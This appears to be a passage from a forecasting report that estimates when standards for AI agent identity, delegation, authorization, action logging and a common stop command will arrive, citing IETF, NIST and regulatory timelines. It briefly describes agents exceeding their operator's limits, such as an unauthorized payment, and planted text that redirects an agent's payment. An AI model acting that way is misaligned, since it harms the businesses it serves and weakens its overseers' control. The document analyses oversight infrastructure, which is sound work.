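The IETF's recent work gives a second estimate for authentication. Protected Resource Metadata was published about two years after the OAuth group adopted it. The AIMS guide became a working-group draft by September 2026, so at the same pace it would be published around September 2028. It could take longer, because any of the unfinished drafts it depends on could be delayed, and because engineers had already worked on Protected Resource Metadata for years before the group adopted it.

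Companies can give agents their own identities without waiting for AIMS, and just over a fifth already did, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite. Use of Amazon's stricter credential service grew from a similar share of servers to half in two years. Agents may take longer because many organizations run them on shared keys, which are slow to replace. There is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2029, a survey of at least 500 organizations that run agents will find that at least half give each agent its own identity.

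The probability for delegation is slightly below 50% because the deadline falls just before the midpoint. In 2026, the IETF's reviewers also still disagreed about what the problem was. If a standard does arrive, login providers and cloud companies stand to gain most, since they run the servers that would issue a new token at each handover. A specialist could win business where a delegation chain crosses several clouds, much as Okta did with Cross App Access.

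AuthZEN has an advantage that XACML lacked, because a firm can send its agents' MCP calls through a single gateway and check permissions there. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, and adding a check to each would repeat XACML's main problem. The probability is still only 35% because the large cloud providers already have their own decision services and little reason to make them interchangeable. For the same reason, there is an 85% chance that Amazon, Google and Microsoft will still have different policy languages for their own services at the end of 2030.

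The estimate for action records combines several steps. There is perhaps a 70% chance that the IETF creates the AUDIT group by the end of 2027, and a 65% chance that such a group then finishes a format by the end of 2030. If the IETF does not deliver one, another body has about a 20% chance of doing so:

0.70 × 0.65 + (1 − 0.70 × 0.65) × 0.20 ≈ 0.56

The European logging standards for the AI Act will probably be ready sooner. They would pass the test only if they defined a common format for linking the person, the agents and the action, rather than just listing the events a company must record.

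A standard for stopping agents is the least likely, even though governments have begun to ask developers to be able to stop them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from October, recommends that developers build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and they don't define a command that one company could send to stop another company's agent.

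NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of a "control incident" also covers only part of what Dana's firm would want to stop. To qualify, an agent must take significant actions that nobody instructed and that violate its operator's limits. If agent A exceeded its payment limit on its own, that could qualify, and the agencies list unauthorized financial transactions as an example. If planted text told A to pay a different account, the agencies would treat the payment as instructed by an attacker, so it would not qualify. The firm would want to halt A just as quickly in either case.

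NIST has been slow to revise its guides to incident response. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, dates them to 1991, 2004, 2012 and 2025, with gaps of 13, 8 and 13 years. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop, lists an update for AI among future work. Even if that update took only four years, half the shortest past gap, it would appear in 2029. NIST can publish shorter documents much faster, as it did with the October practices, but neither kind of guidance would by itself make two suppliers' stop commands compatible.

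### A severe incident or a binding law

Suppose that before the end of 2027, an agent at an ordinary business causes at least $1 billion in losses, and an official investigation attributes the losses to the agent's actions. The chance of this is perhaps 25%. Alternatively, suppose the United States or the EU adopts a binding rule by then that requires the relevant function for ordinary business agents, not just high-risk ones. The chance of that is about 15%. Either event would change the forecasts:

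| Outcome | Current probability | After the incident | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of organizations give each agent an identity by end of 2029 | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Authentication RFC by end of 2028 | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Delegation specification by end of 2029 | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| AuthZEN at two large clouds by end of 2029 | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Format for action records by end of 2030 | 55% | 65% | 75% |
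| Common stop command by end of 2030 | 25% | 40% | 45% |

The current probabilities already include the chance of such events. A common stop command has a 25% chance of success overall. The chance of an incident is also 25%, and the chance of success after one is 40%, so the chance of success without an incident is 20% (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%).

Among the controls that companies can already use, an incident would speed up the adoption of separate identities for agents the most. It could bring widespread use forward by a year or two, much as the 2015 theft of federal personnel records did for strong authentication at US agencies. A delegation specification would probably arrive only a few months sooner, since its drafters would still have to agree on what happens when permissions cross between companies. Controls for stopping agents could arrive two years or more sooner, because they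 have had little attention so far and a large loss would bring engineers and money to them.

An incident could instead reduce the need for a common way to control agents, because businesses might respond by withdrawing them from risky work. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar step after the 2026 incidents, when part of their response was to cut off internet access.

A law's effect depends on whether it takes effect on schedule and how precisely it states what it requires. The EU has already postponed its rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months. Another delay of that length would probably push the forecast date for action records back by less than a year, because companies need those records for payments and audits anyway.

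Bank regulators could act without new legislation. OCC (2026) gives US bank examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI in activities including payments and credit decisions. It covers human oversight, auditability and suppliers, and includes an example of how to sort agents into risk tiers. If examiners at many banks began asking for the same records, the banks would have a strong reason to demand one format from their software suppliers. That could move the date for action records about a year earlier. The framework would have less effect on delegation between a bank and companies that the OCC does not supervise.

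### Published timelines

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give one of the few dated forecasts for an AI governance standard. They propose a machine-readable "nutrition label" that would travel with an AI system and describe its bias, energy use and data sources. Counting from August 2026, their timeline has three stages:

- Public buyers: within one to two years, by August 2028, major government purchasers begin to require the labels.
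- Cloud providers: after about three years, around August 2029, the large providers converge on one format.
- Formal approval: within four to five years, by August 2031, bodies such as ISO may ratify it.

Wasi and colleagues think the label can work without formal approval. They expect purchasing cycles and committees, rather than the speed of AI development, to set the pace. They point out that the EU's data protection law took six years from proposal to enforcement, and that ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, took roughly a decade to spread widely.

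Their dates for formal approval are close to the midpoints for delegation and action records, although a label is simpler to standardize than a chain of permissions because it describes a system before anyone buys it and does not have to work during each request. The order of their stages also fits the history of OAuth, which large companies used before the IETF approved version 2.0.

The three-year estimate for cloud providers is harder to accept, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google accepted common logins but never agreed on a permission language. A label might be more like a login, since it could help a provider sell to customers in several countries. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which spread after the 2021 executive order and later purchasing rules, but the Orange Book's stricter classes are a less encouraging precedent.

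NIST has announced a good deal of work on agents but has given few dates. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" in the months after February 2026. The program's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), described voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry would write, and it gave deadlines for public comments but none for finished documents. NIST is therefore more likely to influence the designs that are adopted than to supply them.

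| NIST work | First step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of agent identity | Concept paper, February 2026 | Still "planned" in November |
| Security controls for single agents and groups of agents | Concept paper, August 2025 | No agent draft listed |
| Protection of tokens | Work that began before the agent initiative | Final guidelines, September 2026 |

The security controls come from NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, which adapts NIST's main catalog of controls to five uses of AI. Two of the five concern agents, but the only outline on the project page, from January 2026, covers predictive AI. More than a year after the concept paper, NIST had listed no draft for either agent use.

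The clearest completed item is the token guidelines, which advise on keeping attackers from obtaining tokens and were released in final form on September 15 (NIST, 2026). They apply well beyond agents, but Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists them among the documents NIST planned to use in the agent identity project. NIST finished the part on familiar technology first, which fits authentication's earlier place in the forecast. There is a 65% chance that NIST will publish at least a draft practice guide from the demonstration project by the end of 2027. The chance of a final version by then is only about 25%, because the project must first choose products and build a working system to describe.

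The OAuth working group's own target for OAuth 2.1 is December 2026, but a text that leaves the group still needs wider review and editing before it becomes an RFC. There is a 65% chance that the IETF will publish OAuth 2.1 by the end of 2027. Publication by then would give MCP's authorization rules a finished specification to refer to, but it would not change the forecast for delegation across several agents. A delay into 2028 would move the midpoint of that forecast from January 2030 to about the end of 2030, because the same reviewers handle many of the agent drafts.
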